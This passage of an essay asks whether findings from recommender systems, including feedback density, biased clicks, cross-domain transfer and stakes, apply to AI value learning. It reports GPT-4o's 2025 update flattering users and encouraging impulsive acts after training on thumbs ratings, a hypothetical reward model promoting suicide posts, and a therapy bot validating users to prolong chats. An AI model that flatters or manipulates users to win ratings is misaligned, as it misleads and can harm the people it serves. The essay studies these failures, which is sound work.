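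Spam filters are a more encouraging case, because they improved people's inboxes substantially. Email providers and their customers mostly wanted the same thing, much as employers and job seekers did on Griffith's site. Over the same period, however, outsiders lost most of their organised ability to challenge the filtering rules. Gamba and colleagues take this as a warning that software can get better for individuals while they lose any say in how it works.

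Gamba and colleagues see a similar pattern forming around AI agents, which carry out tasks for people. Many agents now connect to other software through the Model Context Protocol, a standard that Anthropic released in late 2024 and later donated to a foundation. Platform companies sit on the foundation's governing board, while organisations representing users have no formal standing. Gamba and colleagues stress that these arrangements are new and still open to challenge. Their evidence concerns who sets the rules for agents and does not show that AI developers are maximising engagement.

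How a developer earns its money will probably matter too. A customer who pays an AI to finish a task wants it done well and quickly, which is closer to the job site than to a video feed. A companion chatbot that earned more from longer conversations would be closer to the feed. Payment gives a developer a reason to serve customers well only as far as they can judge what they are getting, and Schleef's participants judged it poorly. A customer can run a program to see whether it works, but may not know for years whether career advice was good. A developer that sincerely wanted to give good advice would then have the Netflix engineer's problem of not knowing what to measure.

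## What plentiful feedback does and does not teach a system

A video platform gets plenty of feedback, whatever its value, because users react to nearly everything it shows them, usually within seconds. An AI that advises people on rare and important decisions would get much less. This is the first of the three differences that doubters point to, and it weakens some lessons from recommenders but may strengthen others.

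### From fifty billion records to half a rating

Dense feedback consists of frequent, quick signals of a person's response to nearly everything a system does. Frequency and delay are simple to measure, but it is harder to judge how directly a signal reflects what the designers want to know. A frequent, quick signal can still be only loosely related to it.

Recommender systems can collect very dense feedback. *UniFormer* (Chen, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) reports that the platform of Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, has more than 400 million daily users and records more than 50 billion interactions a day, or roughly 125 per user. For Kuaishou's live streams, *Reward Guided Decoding for Generative Recommendation* (2026) describes a model that trains continuously on logs organised in a 30-second sliding window. The model in *Recurrent Preference Memory for Efficient Long-Sequence Generative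 Recommendation* (2026) used 46 days of logs from a short-video platform, with over 500 billion interactions from about 500 million people. With so much data, random error almost disappears, and Chen and colleagues treat a relative improvement of 0.05 per cent in their main accuracy score as highly significant.

Kuaishou also collects a more direct signal of satisfaction, but far less of it. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a one-tap question shown under some videos: "Are you satisfied with this video?" The question appears on about 0.5 per cent of views, and people answer it less than 2 per cent of the time, which gives at most about one answer per 10,000 views. Someone who watched 100 videos a day would, on average, answer at most about once every 100 days. A video with a million views could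 collect up to about 100 answers, so the platform can learn much more about what viewers in general think of a video than about what suits any one viewer.

AI assistants also get little direct feedback. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) followed 372 software developers who used a chat assistant over nine weeks. They could rate any answer with a thumbs up or down, but did so on about 200 of 36,000 turns, or roughly half a rating per person. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) found positive feedback in only 1.25 per cent of users' messages, because satisfied people often end the conversation without commenting. Dissatisfied people leave too, so a developer cannot tell from silence alone whether a user was satisfied. In interviews for *Feedback by Design* (2026), some users said they would abandon a task if the assistant had not completed it within 15 to 20 minutes, and others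 preferred rewriting their request to explaining what was wrong.

Feedback on whether an AI served someone's values is scarcer still. Suppose an AI helps a woman decide whether her father should move into a care home. She makes the decision once. The results emerge over months and are hard to separate from the effects of his health and the quality of the staff, and she never finds out how the other choice would have gone. She may have no reason to tell the AI what happened.

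| Signal | How often | Delay | What it bears on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kuaishou's records of behaviour | About 125 per user per day | Seconds | Reaction to one item |
| Kuaishou's satisfaction question | At most 1 answer per 10,000 views | Seconds | Satisfaction with one video |
| Thumbs on the developers' assistant | About 0.5 per user in nine weeks | Usually short | Usefulness of one answer |
| How the care-home decision turned out | Once, if ever | Months or years | What the family cares about |

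### Why less feedback cuts both ways

Recommenders became good at prediction under the conditions in the table's first row. Netflix's viewing-based model needed data from hundreds of thousands of viewers to outperform human descriptions of the titles. An AI that advises on a decision few people have faced, and gets feedback from few of them, cannot rely on the same method, so the optimistic lesson from recommenders is weaker for it.

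The failures of recommender systems may carry over to value learning with more force. If a platform with 50 billion new records a day struggles to tell whether its users are glad they spent time on it, there is little reason to expect a system with half a rating per person to do better.

Recommender systems' failures with plentiful feedback are evidence that systems with less feedback will also fail only if the same causes are present, so each cause has to be checked separately. Plentiful feedback may have given recommenders a detailed but wrong picture of what users want, in which case having less of it would help. A company's commercial goals may or may not recur at an AI developer. The inversion problem, the difficulty of inferring what people want from what they do, recurs wherever a system learns from hurried reactions, though less so where it learns from considered instructions.

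The abundance of behavioural data may also be a cause, and this cause counts against the inference. Li and colleagues explain that in ordinary training, behavioural records overwhelm the few survey answers. Each record adjusts the model slightly, so when there are 10,000 views for every answer, the answers hardly affect the result. To prevent this, they gave the answers a small set of parameters that the behavioural records could not change. This part of the model learned to rank videos by reported satisfaction, and the main model then learned partly from that ranking.

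In a week-long experiment in two parts of the app, reported satisfaction rose by 0.9 per cent in one and 0.5 per cent in the other, and dissatisfaction fell by 0.7 and 1.1 per cent respectively. So a tiny number of direct answers can improve a system that already has billions of indirect signals. But watch time rose as well, so we learn little from the experiment about cases where satisfaction and watch time conflict. The researchers, nearly all of them at Kuaishou, had also validated the answers by showing that they agreed with viewers' behaviour, which is a strange test for a measure meant to correct behavioural signals. They distinguish their question, which is about a viewer's immediate experience, from questionnaires about values.

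A system without plentiful click data would not have this particular problem. Its designers would have to rely on answers people give deliberately, as the designers of early recommenders did, but they could still have too few of them. *KuaiLive-M3* (2026), a dataset from live streaming, contains 35.8 million viewing records and 25,403 survey answers. Adding the answers improved some models, but a method for predicting the missing answers did no better than the best model trained on behaviour alone. The researchers attribute this to the shortage of answers.

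### When more clicks stop helping

A small calculation separates the errors that more data can cure from those it cannot. Suppose a video has some true value to a viewer, and each click-based measurement of that value is off by a fixed bias *b* plus random noise. Averaging many measurements cancels the noise, since some of it is positive and some negative, but leaves the bias untouched. For *n* measurements,

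expected squared error = *b*² + variance ÷ *n*

where the variance describes how noisy a single measurement is. The table uses a bias of 0.5 and a variance of 4, and compares clicks with survey answers that are just as noisy but have no bias.

| Number of measurements | Error from clicks | Error from unbiased answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.25 | 4.00 |
| 16 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 100 | 0.29 | 0.04 |
| 1,000,000 | just over 0.25 | almost 0 |

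The error never falls below 0.25, however many clicks the platform collects. Sixteen unbiased answers also bring it down to 0.25, and seventeen give a lower error than any number of clicks. With only one click or one answer, though, the click is nearly as good. Bias matters most when data are plentiful, as they are on the big platforms. As with the smart pantry, checking how accurately the system predicts behaviour would not reveal the bias.

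The example is heavily simplified. A bias that is the same for every video doesn't harm a ranking, because adding 0.5 to every score leaves the order unchanged. Biases can distort the ranking when they differ between videos, such as when clicks overrate a compulsive video by 1 but don't overrate a useful one at all.

A platform could also estimate the bias and subtract it. Suppose it has one survey answer on each of 100 videos, and enough clicks on each to average out their noise. The average gap between clicks and answers then estimates *b* with an expected squared error of 4 ÷ 100, or 0.04. Subtracting that estimate would reduce the error from 0.25 to 0.04 for every other video with the same bias, which is why Kleinberg and Mullainathan's proposal to survey a small sample is attractive. If the bias varies between people or kinds of video, the platform needs a separate sample for each.

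Real survey answers are biased too, and the few people who respond may differ from those who don't. The noise in repeated clicks is also not independent, so a hundred clicks by one person on a bored evening contain less information than the formula assumes. The example also ignores the system's influence on the reactions it collects.

### Users who steer the feed

Many people know that a feed learns from them and act accordingly. Someone might skip a song she enjoys because she doesn't want a week of similar songs. Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) tested for this behaviour in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, using a music player they had built. They analysed data from 657 participants, who each listened to songs in two five-minute sessions. Before the second session, the researchers told one group that the system would pay more attention to likes and dislikes, told another that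 it would pay more attention to listening time, and gave a third no new information. The player actually chose songs at random throughout.

Participants in the first group liked or disliked an average of 11.7 songs, compared with 6.4 in the group told about listening time. The first group may partly have been doing what they thought the researchers wanted. But the listening-time group gave about three fewer likes and dislikes than the group given no new information, even though its instructions didn't mention likes or dislikes. Participants in the listening-time group seem to have reasoned that likes no longer mattered much.

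The researchers also told half of all participants to expect personal recommendations at the end. This half gave 3.6 more likes and dislikes and made three more skips within the first five seconds of a song. Cen and colleagues found no clear sign that information about the system mattered more to this half, which they call surprising. One would expect it to if people were steering, since this half stood to gain from doing so. The participants' own reports support the steering explanation, as nearly half said they did it on real platforms, for instance by browsing in private mode or keeping separate accounts for different moods.

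A like can be a request about future recommendations as well as a reaction to the present one. *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (2025), which draws on interviews with users, similarly distinguishes between implicit feedback that people give intentionally and unintentionally. One viewer may linger on a video out of habit and another because she wants more like it, and both would leave the same record. Some people also use feedback to influence what others see. Of the 100 users of recommendation platforms surveyed in *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata, 2026), 32 had deliberately engaged with content, or avoided it, for this reason.

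Strategic steering by users complicates value learning because data gathered under one algorithm may not show how people would behave under another, so the bias *b* can change whenever the system does. But steering can also bring the record closer to people's considered preferences, provided that they make the effort and the system interprets their behaviour correctly. The woman who skips a song she enjoys gives better evidence of what she wants next week than she would by listening.

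*The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) models how much effort that takes. As in the model by Kleinberg and colleagues, System 2 decides whether to engage and System 1 decides for how long. Of the two kinds of content, one is more tempting and holds everyone for longer, while the other does this particular user more good. The platform recommends whichever kind it predicts will produce more engagement.

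Suppose the tempting videos hold her for ten minutes on average and the worthwhile ones for four. She has to refuse more than 60 per cent of the tempting videos before the platform expects less engagement from them than from the others. Each refusal costs her whatever good the tempting video would have done her, and she gets the benefit only later. When other users' behaviour pushes the platform strongly towards tempting content, refusing pays only if the number of steps she looks ahead is greater than

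*r*(worthwhile) ÷ (*r*(worthwhile) − *r*(tempting))

where *r* is how much good an item does her. If the two values are 5 and 4, she has to look more than five steps ahead. If they are 5 and 4.9, she has to look more than fifty ahead, though she also loses less by giving in. A user with a shorter horizon will engage fully with the tempting videos, and the platform will go on recommending them.

A signal that requires a small sacrifice can reduce this burden. If she has a button for showing disinterest, and pressing it lowers her payoff by 0.1, the critical horizon in the first case falls from 5 steps to 3.5. She can now watch some of the tempting videos and still make clear that she would rather have the others. However, platforms' experience with controls suggests that few people would press the button, and the model isn't based on data. It also assumes that users know what each kind of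 content is worth to them and that the algorithm knows how users have decided to behave. Shirali nevertheless gives a plausible chatbot example, in which a therapy bot keeps people talking by validating their feelings while their progress stalls.

### Quick ratings in an assistant's training

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then used in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days after completing the rollout. The new version was sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

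OpenAI trains its models partly by scoring their responses with several reward signals and making high-scoring responses more likely. The resulting behaviour depends on what the signals measure and how each is weighted, as it does with the ranking formula at X. The April update added a signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also acknowledges that users' ratings sometimes favour more agreeable answers.

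OpenAI's standard evaluations of the new version looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific pre-release test for sycophancy and decided to release the version based on the users' response. In a shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

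This is fairly good evidence that a cause of the recommenders' failures can recur in an assistant. OpenAI had plenty of ratings. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, so if only one in a hundred had rated one answer a week, OpenAI would have received five million ratings a week. Testing the update on more people would only have measured more precisely how much they liked it, which was not in doubt.

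The evidence that the ratings caused the problem is limited, because the update also changed how the model used memory and fresh data, and OpenAI published no experiment that isolates the effect of the ratings. OpenAI is also the only source for what happened inside the company, and it calls its diagnosis an early assessment. If the diagnosis is right, another reward signal had kept the bias under control until the balance between the signals shifted. That is encouraging, since it suggests developers can control such bias by combining quick ratings with other evidence.

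OpenAI noticed the problem within days, probably because flattery is visible in a single answer. Bad advice about a father's care might not come to light for years. The company said it would weigh long-term satisfaction heavily when it collects feedback, and would block releases over testers' concerns even when experiments with users look good. Like the sixteen answers, the second commitment lets a few careful judgements override many quick ones.

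### What a language model knows before anyone rates it

The main objection to worrying about scarce feedback is that developers train language models on a vast quantity of human writing before any user rates an answer. Much of this writing is about what people want, what they regret and how they advise one another. A recommender that learns only from behaviour starts without this background, whereas a language model might already know enough about people in general to need only a few signals from each person.

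Suppose a model can use what it has learned from text to guess the value of something to a person with an expected squared error of 0.25. By the earlier arithmetic, that guess is as accurate as an estimate from 16 unbiased answers. If the model is right to give its guess the weight of 16 answers, the person's first real answer gets only 1/17 of the total weight. This is a sensible precaution against noise when the person's values are typical, but when they are unusual, it takes 16 answers to move the model even halfway from its first guess to the truth.

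The GPT-4o episode provides some evidence for the objection. OpenAI reduced much of the harm within hours by changing the system prompt, the written instructions that the model receives before each conversation. It needed no new ratings to do this. A few lines of text could have this effect only because the model had already learned what such instructions mean. A recommender trained only on clicks has learned nothing comparable. Still, the model had also learned what sycophancy is, and this did not stop it from learning to flatter people when its training rewarded flattery.

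Language also makes feedback less scarce than the number of thumbs ratings suggests. *Reading Between the Lines* inferred developers' satisfaction from the sentiment of their messages, which allowed it to evaluate about 67 per cent of conversations, compared with 2 per cent using thumbs ratings. Zhao and colleagues' system for inferring motives from screenshots also drew on what a language model had learned from text.

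Inferring the quality of an answer from a user's reaction can be unreliable. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025), a study of feedback in people's ordinary chat messages, describes this feedback in its subtitle as "noisy as a learning signal". An apparent complaint may have causes other than a bad answer, and the researchers examined two of them, badly written requests and refusals by the model. Users also react to how the conversation is going at the time, so a developer can be delighted with code that fails a month later.

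*User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026), whose title states its conclusion, offers more direct evidence against the objection. The researchers had a language model revise its answers, once with the user's feedback and once with only the conversation, and automatically checked whether each revision had dealt with the user's complaint. If models had already learned from text what people would object to, the feedback should have added little. The researchers also asked whether each piece of feedback would improve the answer for anyone or merely reflected one user's taste. General knowledge from text could in principle replace the first kind of feedback but hardly the second.

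Fedorova and colleagues found a related limit while studying how readers influence one another's recommendations. They took a small language model trained on general text and trained it further on records from the book site Goodreads. It mostly recommended popular books to readers with unusual tastes, who would have preferred niche ones. A larger model might have done better, and the additional training on a mostly mainstream readership may have caused the problem. In a simulation, recommendations for some of these readers improved significantly when many mainstream readers supplied the missing feedback by deliberately adding niche books to their shelves.

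## Whether findings about small, low-stakes choices extend to large ones

A woman deciding whether to move her father into a care home gives an AI very little feedback, and her decision matters much more than picking a video. Doubters who say that recommenders deal only in small, low-stakes choices are raising two objections. The first is that recommenders cover only a narrow part of what people choose between, and the second is that each choice matters little. These problems can occur separately. Buying a house is a familiar kind of choice with high stakes, while choosing between two flavours of a drink that nobody has made yet is new but trivial. Evidence from recommenders could therefore fail to extend to other choices for either reason alone.

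### Reweighting what researchers have measured

Arithmetic can correct some differences in range. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, imagine a randomised trial in Los Angeles whose results somebody wants to use in New York, where people are older on average. If the researchers measured the treatment's effect in each age group, they can average those effects again using New York's mix of ages:

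effect in New York = sum over age groups of (effect in that group in Los Angeles × that group's share of New York)

In its simplest form, Pearl and Bareinboim's transport formula estimates an effect in a new population by weighting the effect measured in each subgroup by that subgroup's share of the new population. The same arithmetic applies to a system that predicts what people want. If it is right about 80 per cent of routine choices and 55 per cent of consequential ones, its overall accuracy depends on the proportion of each.

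| Routine choices | Consequential choices | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 0.9 × 80 + 0.1 × 55 = 77.5% |
| 20% | 80% | 0.2 × 80 + 0.8 × 55 = 60% |

A company that tested the system on a shopping site might report the figure in the top row. If people then used the system mainly for big decisions, they would get the figure in the bottom row, even though the system had not changed. The overall score does not apply to the new mix of decisions, but the two separate scores might.

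Demographers have reweighted figures like this for a century. Pearl and Bareinboim worked out when doing so is legitimate. The result for each group has to be the same in both places, and this can fail when researchers group people by a stand-in for what matters. Suppose the researchers recorded language skill instead of age, and the two cities have the same age distribution, but New Yorkers learn the language sooner. A New Yorker with a given level of skill is then younger than someone in Los Angeles with the same skill. Reweighting by skill would introduce an error into a result that needed no correction. Grouping choices by price could cause a similar error, because a $500 purchase is routine for some customers and consequential for others.

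The system may also change the mix of small and large choices people bring to it. Pearl and Bareinboim show that when a treatment changes the size of each group, the groups' results must be weighted by their shares under the treatment. If consequential questions make up 10 per cent of what people ask an assistant at first and 40 per cent once they trust it, its overall accuracy falls from 77.5 to 70 per cent, even though its accuracy on each kind of question is unchanged.

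Reweighting doesn't help with a kind of choice that nobody has observed, because the sum needs an accuracy figure for every group and this group has none. In Pearl and Bareinboim's method, researchers mark on a causal diagram each mechanism that might differ between the two settings. If they have to mark every mechanism, no finding carries over. Pearl and Bareinboim also complain that researchers would rather list threats to a generalisation, which looks prudent, than state the assumptions that would justify it. The objection that the observed choices are too small is a threat of this kind until someone identifies which mechanism changes with size.

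### From books to films

Recommender researchers have studied a modest version of this problem, called cross-domain recommendation, in which a system predicts a person's taste in one kind of product from their history with another. *EviSnap* (2026) tests this on Amazon reviews of books, films and music, predicting from each category to each of the others. For each of these six directions, the researchers train the system on 80 per cent of the people who reviewed both kinds of product. For the remaining 20 per cent, the system is given only what they wrote about one kind, such as books, and has to predict how they rated the other, such as films.

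*MIMNet* (2024) describes one such person, whose history consisted of three books on diet and two thrillers. The task was to predict their ratings of two titles from the film section, *Low Impact Step* and *The Gravedancers*. Two older methods blended the five books into a single overall taste and got both ratings wrong. The new method kept the interests separate and got both right. The designers picked the example to show off their method, but it illustrates how a taste can carry over from one domain to another.

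These systems need a mapping between people's tastes in the two domains, which they usually learn from people who appear in both. Such people can be scarce. In the data for *Cross-domain Transfer of Valence Preferences via a Meta-optimization Approach* (2024), only 37,388 of 603,668 book users, about 6 per cent, also appeared among the film users. The researchers conclude that these people alone do not cover all the ways tastes carry over, and they also use data from everyone else.

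Evidence from one domain can also make predictions in another worse, a problem called negative transfer. *A Comprehensive Survey on Cross-Domain Recommendation* (2025) lists it among the open problems and attributes it to methods that transfer information indiscriminately. In *Federated Graph Learning for Cross-Domain Recommendation* (2024), several methods recommended books less accurately when they also learned from other domains, while CD recommendations improved greatly. The book data were already better and more plentiful, so the other domains had less to add.

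Large decisions are probably like the CDs, because a system with little direct evidence about them has more to gain from borrowing evidence about other choices. But its predictions could improve and still be poor. The products also all came from the same shop, where people rate everything in stars. A system could conceivably link film preferences to decisions about a parent's care, since some people have left records of both, but nobody has left a record of living under institutions that do not exist yet.

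### New cases made of familiar parts

A reward model faces new cases all the time, because hardly any of the answers it scores are ones that a person has rated. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, ask what would justify trusting it. They start from three standard assumptions:

1. Consistency: the recorded choice is the one the person would make about that pair of answers.
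2. Unconfoundedness: the people who judged one kind of case do not differ in hidden ways from those who judged another.
3. Positivity: every case has some chance of appearing in the data.

Strict positivity is impossible for language, because nobody can collect judgements on every possible text. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar replace it with a weaker condition, latent positivity, which requires only that every combination of features shared by texts, such as truthfulness and length, has some chance of appearing. This is enough provided that the features capture everything that affects people's judgements.

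This weakens the objection about range, because an outcome that nobody has faced may be a new combination of familiar features. For example, a care home that has not opened yet still has a cost, a distance from the family and a degree of privacy, and an AI may have data on how people weighed these against one another in other choices.

The training data still has to contain the combinations, as an experiment by Kobalczyk and van der Schaar shows. They took answers scored for truthfulness and instruction-following and generated artificial preferences that gave instruction-following three times the weight of truthfulness. They then varied how strongly the two features were correlated in the training data, and tested the reward models on new answers of the same kind and on answers where one feature tended to be high when the other was low.

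| Correlation in training | Accuracy, same kind of answers | Accuracy, features pulling apart |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 67.6% | 57.8% |

The middle column hardly changes, so a developer who tested only on familiar kinds of answer would have noticed almost nothing, even though accuracy on unfamiliar kinds dropped by nearly seven points. The correlation in the full dataset was 0.63, so this condition is ordinary for such data.

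In their other, harder experiment, some labellers judged how helpful answers were and others judged how harmless they were. In the extreme case, each group saw only its own kind of request. All three reward model designs scored just below 55 per cent when predicting how one group would judge the other group's cases, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Including some of the missing combinations of group and request type in training helped, as did a design that discouraged the model from using the type of request as a clue.

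Recommender logs have a similar gap, because nearly every choice on a feed is both small and quick. A system that learned only from these logs could not separate what people want when little is at stake from what they want when they are in a hurry. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar recommend deliberately collecting data in which such factors vary separately, instead of relying on what users happen to do. Here that might mean asking people to think carefully about some small choices and recording their quick reactions to some large ones. They add that their assumptions are sufficient but not strictly necessary, so a system might still generalise when one of them fails, especially if its data come from several settings.

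### Whether people choose better when more is at stake

An optimist could argue that large choices reveal values more faithfully than small ones. Someone may watch a video only because it played automatically, but buying a house takes a deliberate decision. If people take more care as the stakes rise, the gap between their behaviour and their values should shrink, and evidence from recommenders would make value learning look harder than it is.

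*Algorithms as A Vehicle to Reflective Equilibrium* (Ludwig, Mullainathan and colleagues, 2025) describes cases in which people's high-stakes choices may not reflect what they want. It cites a survey in which more than half of Americans aged 60 to 79 wished they had saved more earlier in life, and research showing that people are too ready to buy houses with swimming pools on hot days. In New York City, 47 per cent of people summoned to court for low-level offences did not turn up, although this could lead to an arrest warrant. When researchers redesigned the summons form to put the time and place near the top, the figure fell by seven percentage points. A system that learned from behaviour alone would have inferred that all the absentees preferred to stay away, although some had missed court because they did not understand the form.

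Ludwig and colleagues write a person's mistake as

*ε* = *D* − *D**

where *D* is what the person chooses and *D** is what they would choose after careful thought, with all the information they could feasibly have had. Taking choices at face value assumes that *ε* is zero. Nudges, such as enrolling workers in a pension unless they opt out, assume that everyone errs in the same direction. Traditional recommenders assume that among similar people the errors average out to zero.

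If people's errors in large decisions all lean the same way, a recommender that learns from those decisions will learn the errors too, just as it does from biased clicks. Suppose a group of similar workers would each, on reflection, choose to save 10 per cent of their pay, but a confusing form leads them to save about 4 per cent. The system will recommend 4 per cent.

People seem to have more reason to think about large choices but less practice at making them, because such choices are rare. Someone may pick thousands of videos but only a handful of pensions. Regret also doesn't prove that a choice was a mistake. A seventy-year-old can wish they had saved more without giving anything up, but their younger self had bills to pay, and Ludwig and colleagues point out that extra savings might have meant fewer trips to see ageing parents.

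Ludwig and colleagues call *D** a reflective equilibrium, borrowing the term from the philosopher John Rawls, and propose a rough test for it. A developer would show a small random sample of people the same decision with different wording and different suggestions. If their choices stay the same, the developer has some reason to treat those choices as considered. Ludwig and colleagues admit that the test is imperfect, since someone with a firm false belief would pass and someone who rightly sees two options as nearly equal might fail. But it has a practical advantage for large decisions, because nobody has to wait years to see how they turn out.

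People are also more willing to explain themselves when a decision matters to them. Save More Tomorrow, a pension scheme that Ludwig and colleagues take as their model, offered employees a talk with a financial adviser, and 286 of the 315 approached were interested. By contrast, few users of a feed use its controls. After the talks, 28 per cent raised their contributions at once, 56 per cent chose to start at their next pay rise and 16 per cent chose no increase, so a single recommendation would have suited many of them badly. An AI advising on large choices would get fewer signals than a feed does, but it could get much better ones by asking people.

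### Good averages and grave errors

Even if people's large choices were perfect evidence of their values, a system could learn mostly from small ones and be judged by its average performance. Suppose two systems each make 1,000 small decisions, where a mistake does 1 unit of harm, and 10 large ones, where a mistake does 1,000 units.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes on small decisions | 50 | 150 |
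| Mistakes on large decisions | 5 | 1 |
| Overall accuracy | 94.6% | 85.0% |
| Total cost of mistakes | 5,050 | 1,150 |

A is clearly better on average accuracy, but its mistakes do more than four times as much harm. A company that ranks videos can usually ignore this, because viewers skip bad videos and the harm from each mistake is roughly equal. Comparing systems by average accuracy works in that setting, but it would be dangerous to do the same for high-stakes choices.

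Grave errors are also hard to test for. To be 95 per cent confident that a system makes a certain mistake in fewer than one case in 1,000, a developer needs about 3,000 cases in a row without it. A large video platform gets that many in a moment. Collecting as many decisions about a parent's care could take far longer, and someone would have to recognise each mistake.

Rohin Shah, an AI alignment researcher, has described a hypothetical case in which better feedback still leads to such an error. A company trains a reward model on thousands of people's considered judgements, as many as it can afford, but none of the examples covers posts about suicide. The model has learned that encouraging people to do what they want is good, so it strongly recommends posts that encourage suicide to people who want to kill themselves. This matches the pattern in the experiments on reward models, which performed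 well on familiar cases and very poorly on cases outside their data.

High stakes do make it more attractive for an AI to ask before acting. In Russell's hotel example, the robot gained 8 units by asking Harriet before it booked. If every payoff were a hundred times larger, asking would gain 800, while the interruption would bother her no more than before. An AI can reasonably ask about a choice as large as a care home, even though a feed can't reasonably ask about every video.

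### Whether the stakes of a feed are low

The objection about stakes assumes that a recommender's mistakes do little harm. Shah, replying to Vendrov and Nixon's 2019 essay, was not convinced that recommenders do much harm, but he was not convinced that there was no problem either. He went through the four sources the essay cited for harm. Two were news articles, one seemed to be a study of what users believe about Facebook's algorithm, and one found that phones reduce cognitive capacity, which he saw no reason to blame on recommenders. One of the essay's writers conceded that the evidence was weak and speculative but maintained that the case for working on recommenders did not depend on it.

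Randomised experiments mostly point to small average effects. People paid to leave Facebook felt better, but they gave up everything on the site, so the result cannot be attributed to the ranking. In the larger of the experiments that changed only the feed, the average effect on polarisation would move a person from the 50th percentile to about the 51st.

A small average effect can be consistent with large harms to a few people. Suppose a feed lowers well-being by a full standard deviation for one user in 100 and does not affect the rest. The average falls by 0.01 standard deviations. Even a survey of 100,000 people, half with the feed and half without, has a margin of error of about 0.012, so it could easily miss the effect. On a platform with 100 million users, a million people would be much worse off. The experiments could not be expected to find such people, if they exist.

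Courts have looked at individual cases instead. In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found that Meta and YouTube had designed their platforms negligently and failed to warn users of the risks. CBS News' *Meta and YouTube found liable on all charges* reports that the jury awarded $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages to Kaley, a 20-year-old who said that compulsive use since childhood had contributed to her depression and suicidal thoughts. The jury assigned 70 per cent of the responsibility to Meta. Both companies said they would appeal. MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026) reports that a judge refused in June to overturn the verdict.

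The verdict is evidence that grave harm is plausible, but it is weak evidence about how common such harm is or what caused it. Hindustan Times' *Jury finds Meta and Google liable in social media addiction trial* explains that Kaley's lawyers had to show only that the companies' negligence was a "substantial factor" in her harm. Meta pointed to her turbulent home life, and YouTube said she had averaged one minute a day on its short videos. The jurors were not unanimous. They had to disregard the content she saw, because American law shields platforms from liability for it. The case rested on features such as endless feeds, autoplay and notifications, which could keep people watching however the content was ranked. A separate $375 million verdict against Meta in New Mexico concerned child exploitation laws and has little bearing on how feeds infer what people want.

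In February 2026 the European Commission issued preliminary findings that TikTok's addictive design breached the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. It suggested that TikTok phase out infinite scroll, add screen breaks and change its recommender. A confirmed breach could bring a fine of up to 6 per cent of worldwide turnover, according to Help Net Security's *TikTok under EU pressure to change its addictive algorithm* (2026). Computer Weekly's *European Commission* reports that TikTok called the findings "categorically false".

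Further preliminary findings in November dealt with the "rabbit hole effect", in which a feed shows someone more of what they have already watched. Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, says the Commission was concerned about runs of videos on sadness, isolation or body image. This is the inversion problem with higher stakes. A lonely teenager who lingers on videos about loneliness may well watch the next one, and a system that predicts this correctly could still be making her worse off. But the Commission provisionally found that TikTok had failed to assess and reduce the risk properly, and a company can neglect that duty whether the harm is large or small.

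Shah's doubt still looks reasonable for the average user, but it offers less reassurance about vulnerable people, because the experiments were poorly suited to detecting harm to them. If feeds have done serious damage, recommenders do provide evidence about high-stakes failure, and the objection about stakes is much weaker. If they have not, the objection stands, but the most alarming examples of recommenders getting human values wrong did less harm than people supposed.

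### What a ranking leaves out

Some researchers think recommenders learn the wrong kind of thing, whatever the range or stakes of the choices they learn from. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) objects to representing what people care about as an ordering of options, because an ordering records that someone prefers A to B but not why. An ordering can't show whether a person puts career before relationships out of ambition or because of pressure from others, or that someone values honesty because it makes trust possible.

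The missing reasons may hardly matter while the options stay the same, since the ranking is enough to pick the best one, but they matter when a new option appears. Suppose the woman ranks nursing visits at home above every care home she has seen. A care home with a garden might suit them both if her reason is that her father loves his garden, but not if it is that she promised him he would never have to leave. Her ranking is the same in both cases. The argument is therefore a sharper form of the objection about range.

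Edelman and colleagues propose "thick models of value" instead. These models restrict what can count as a value, which rules out addictions and passing fads, and they represent how values support and justify one another. The restrictions are meant to work like a grammar, which limits what counts as a sentence but leaves people free to say what they like.

Their main example is a method called Moral Graph Elicitation, in which a language model interviews people about hard cases, such as how ChatGPT should respond to a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. It asks what they would pay attention to in making the choice. Some people first said that the Bible forbids abortion, but on reflection came to care about whether the girl could consult trusted mentors with more life experience. Participants then judge whether a person would become wiser by moving from one value to another in that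 situation, and these judgements link the values into a graph. In a representative sample of Americans, 89 per cent agreed that the process and its result were fair, even if their own value did not win.

A defender of preferences can reply that an ordering can reflect reasons if the options are described in enough detail, with "a home that breaks my promise" and "a home that does not" as separate entries. Edelman and colleagues allow for this but say there would be too many entries to be practical. This is a serious problem for a list, but perhaps less serious for a model that learns from features, as reward models do.

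Economists can also correct preferences for bias or missing information before using them, which is sometimes called laundering. Edelman and colleagues reply that someone has to decide what counts as a bias, and that this judgement comes from outside the preferences. They are right, but their own proposal also requires someone to decide that access to mentors is a value and that a line about the Bible is a slogan, and a devout participant might reasonably object. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem implies that every method needs some such assumptions. Thick models make more of these assumptions explicit, which makes the assumptions easier to dispute.

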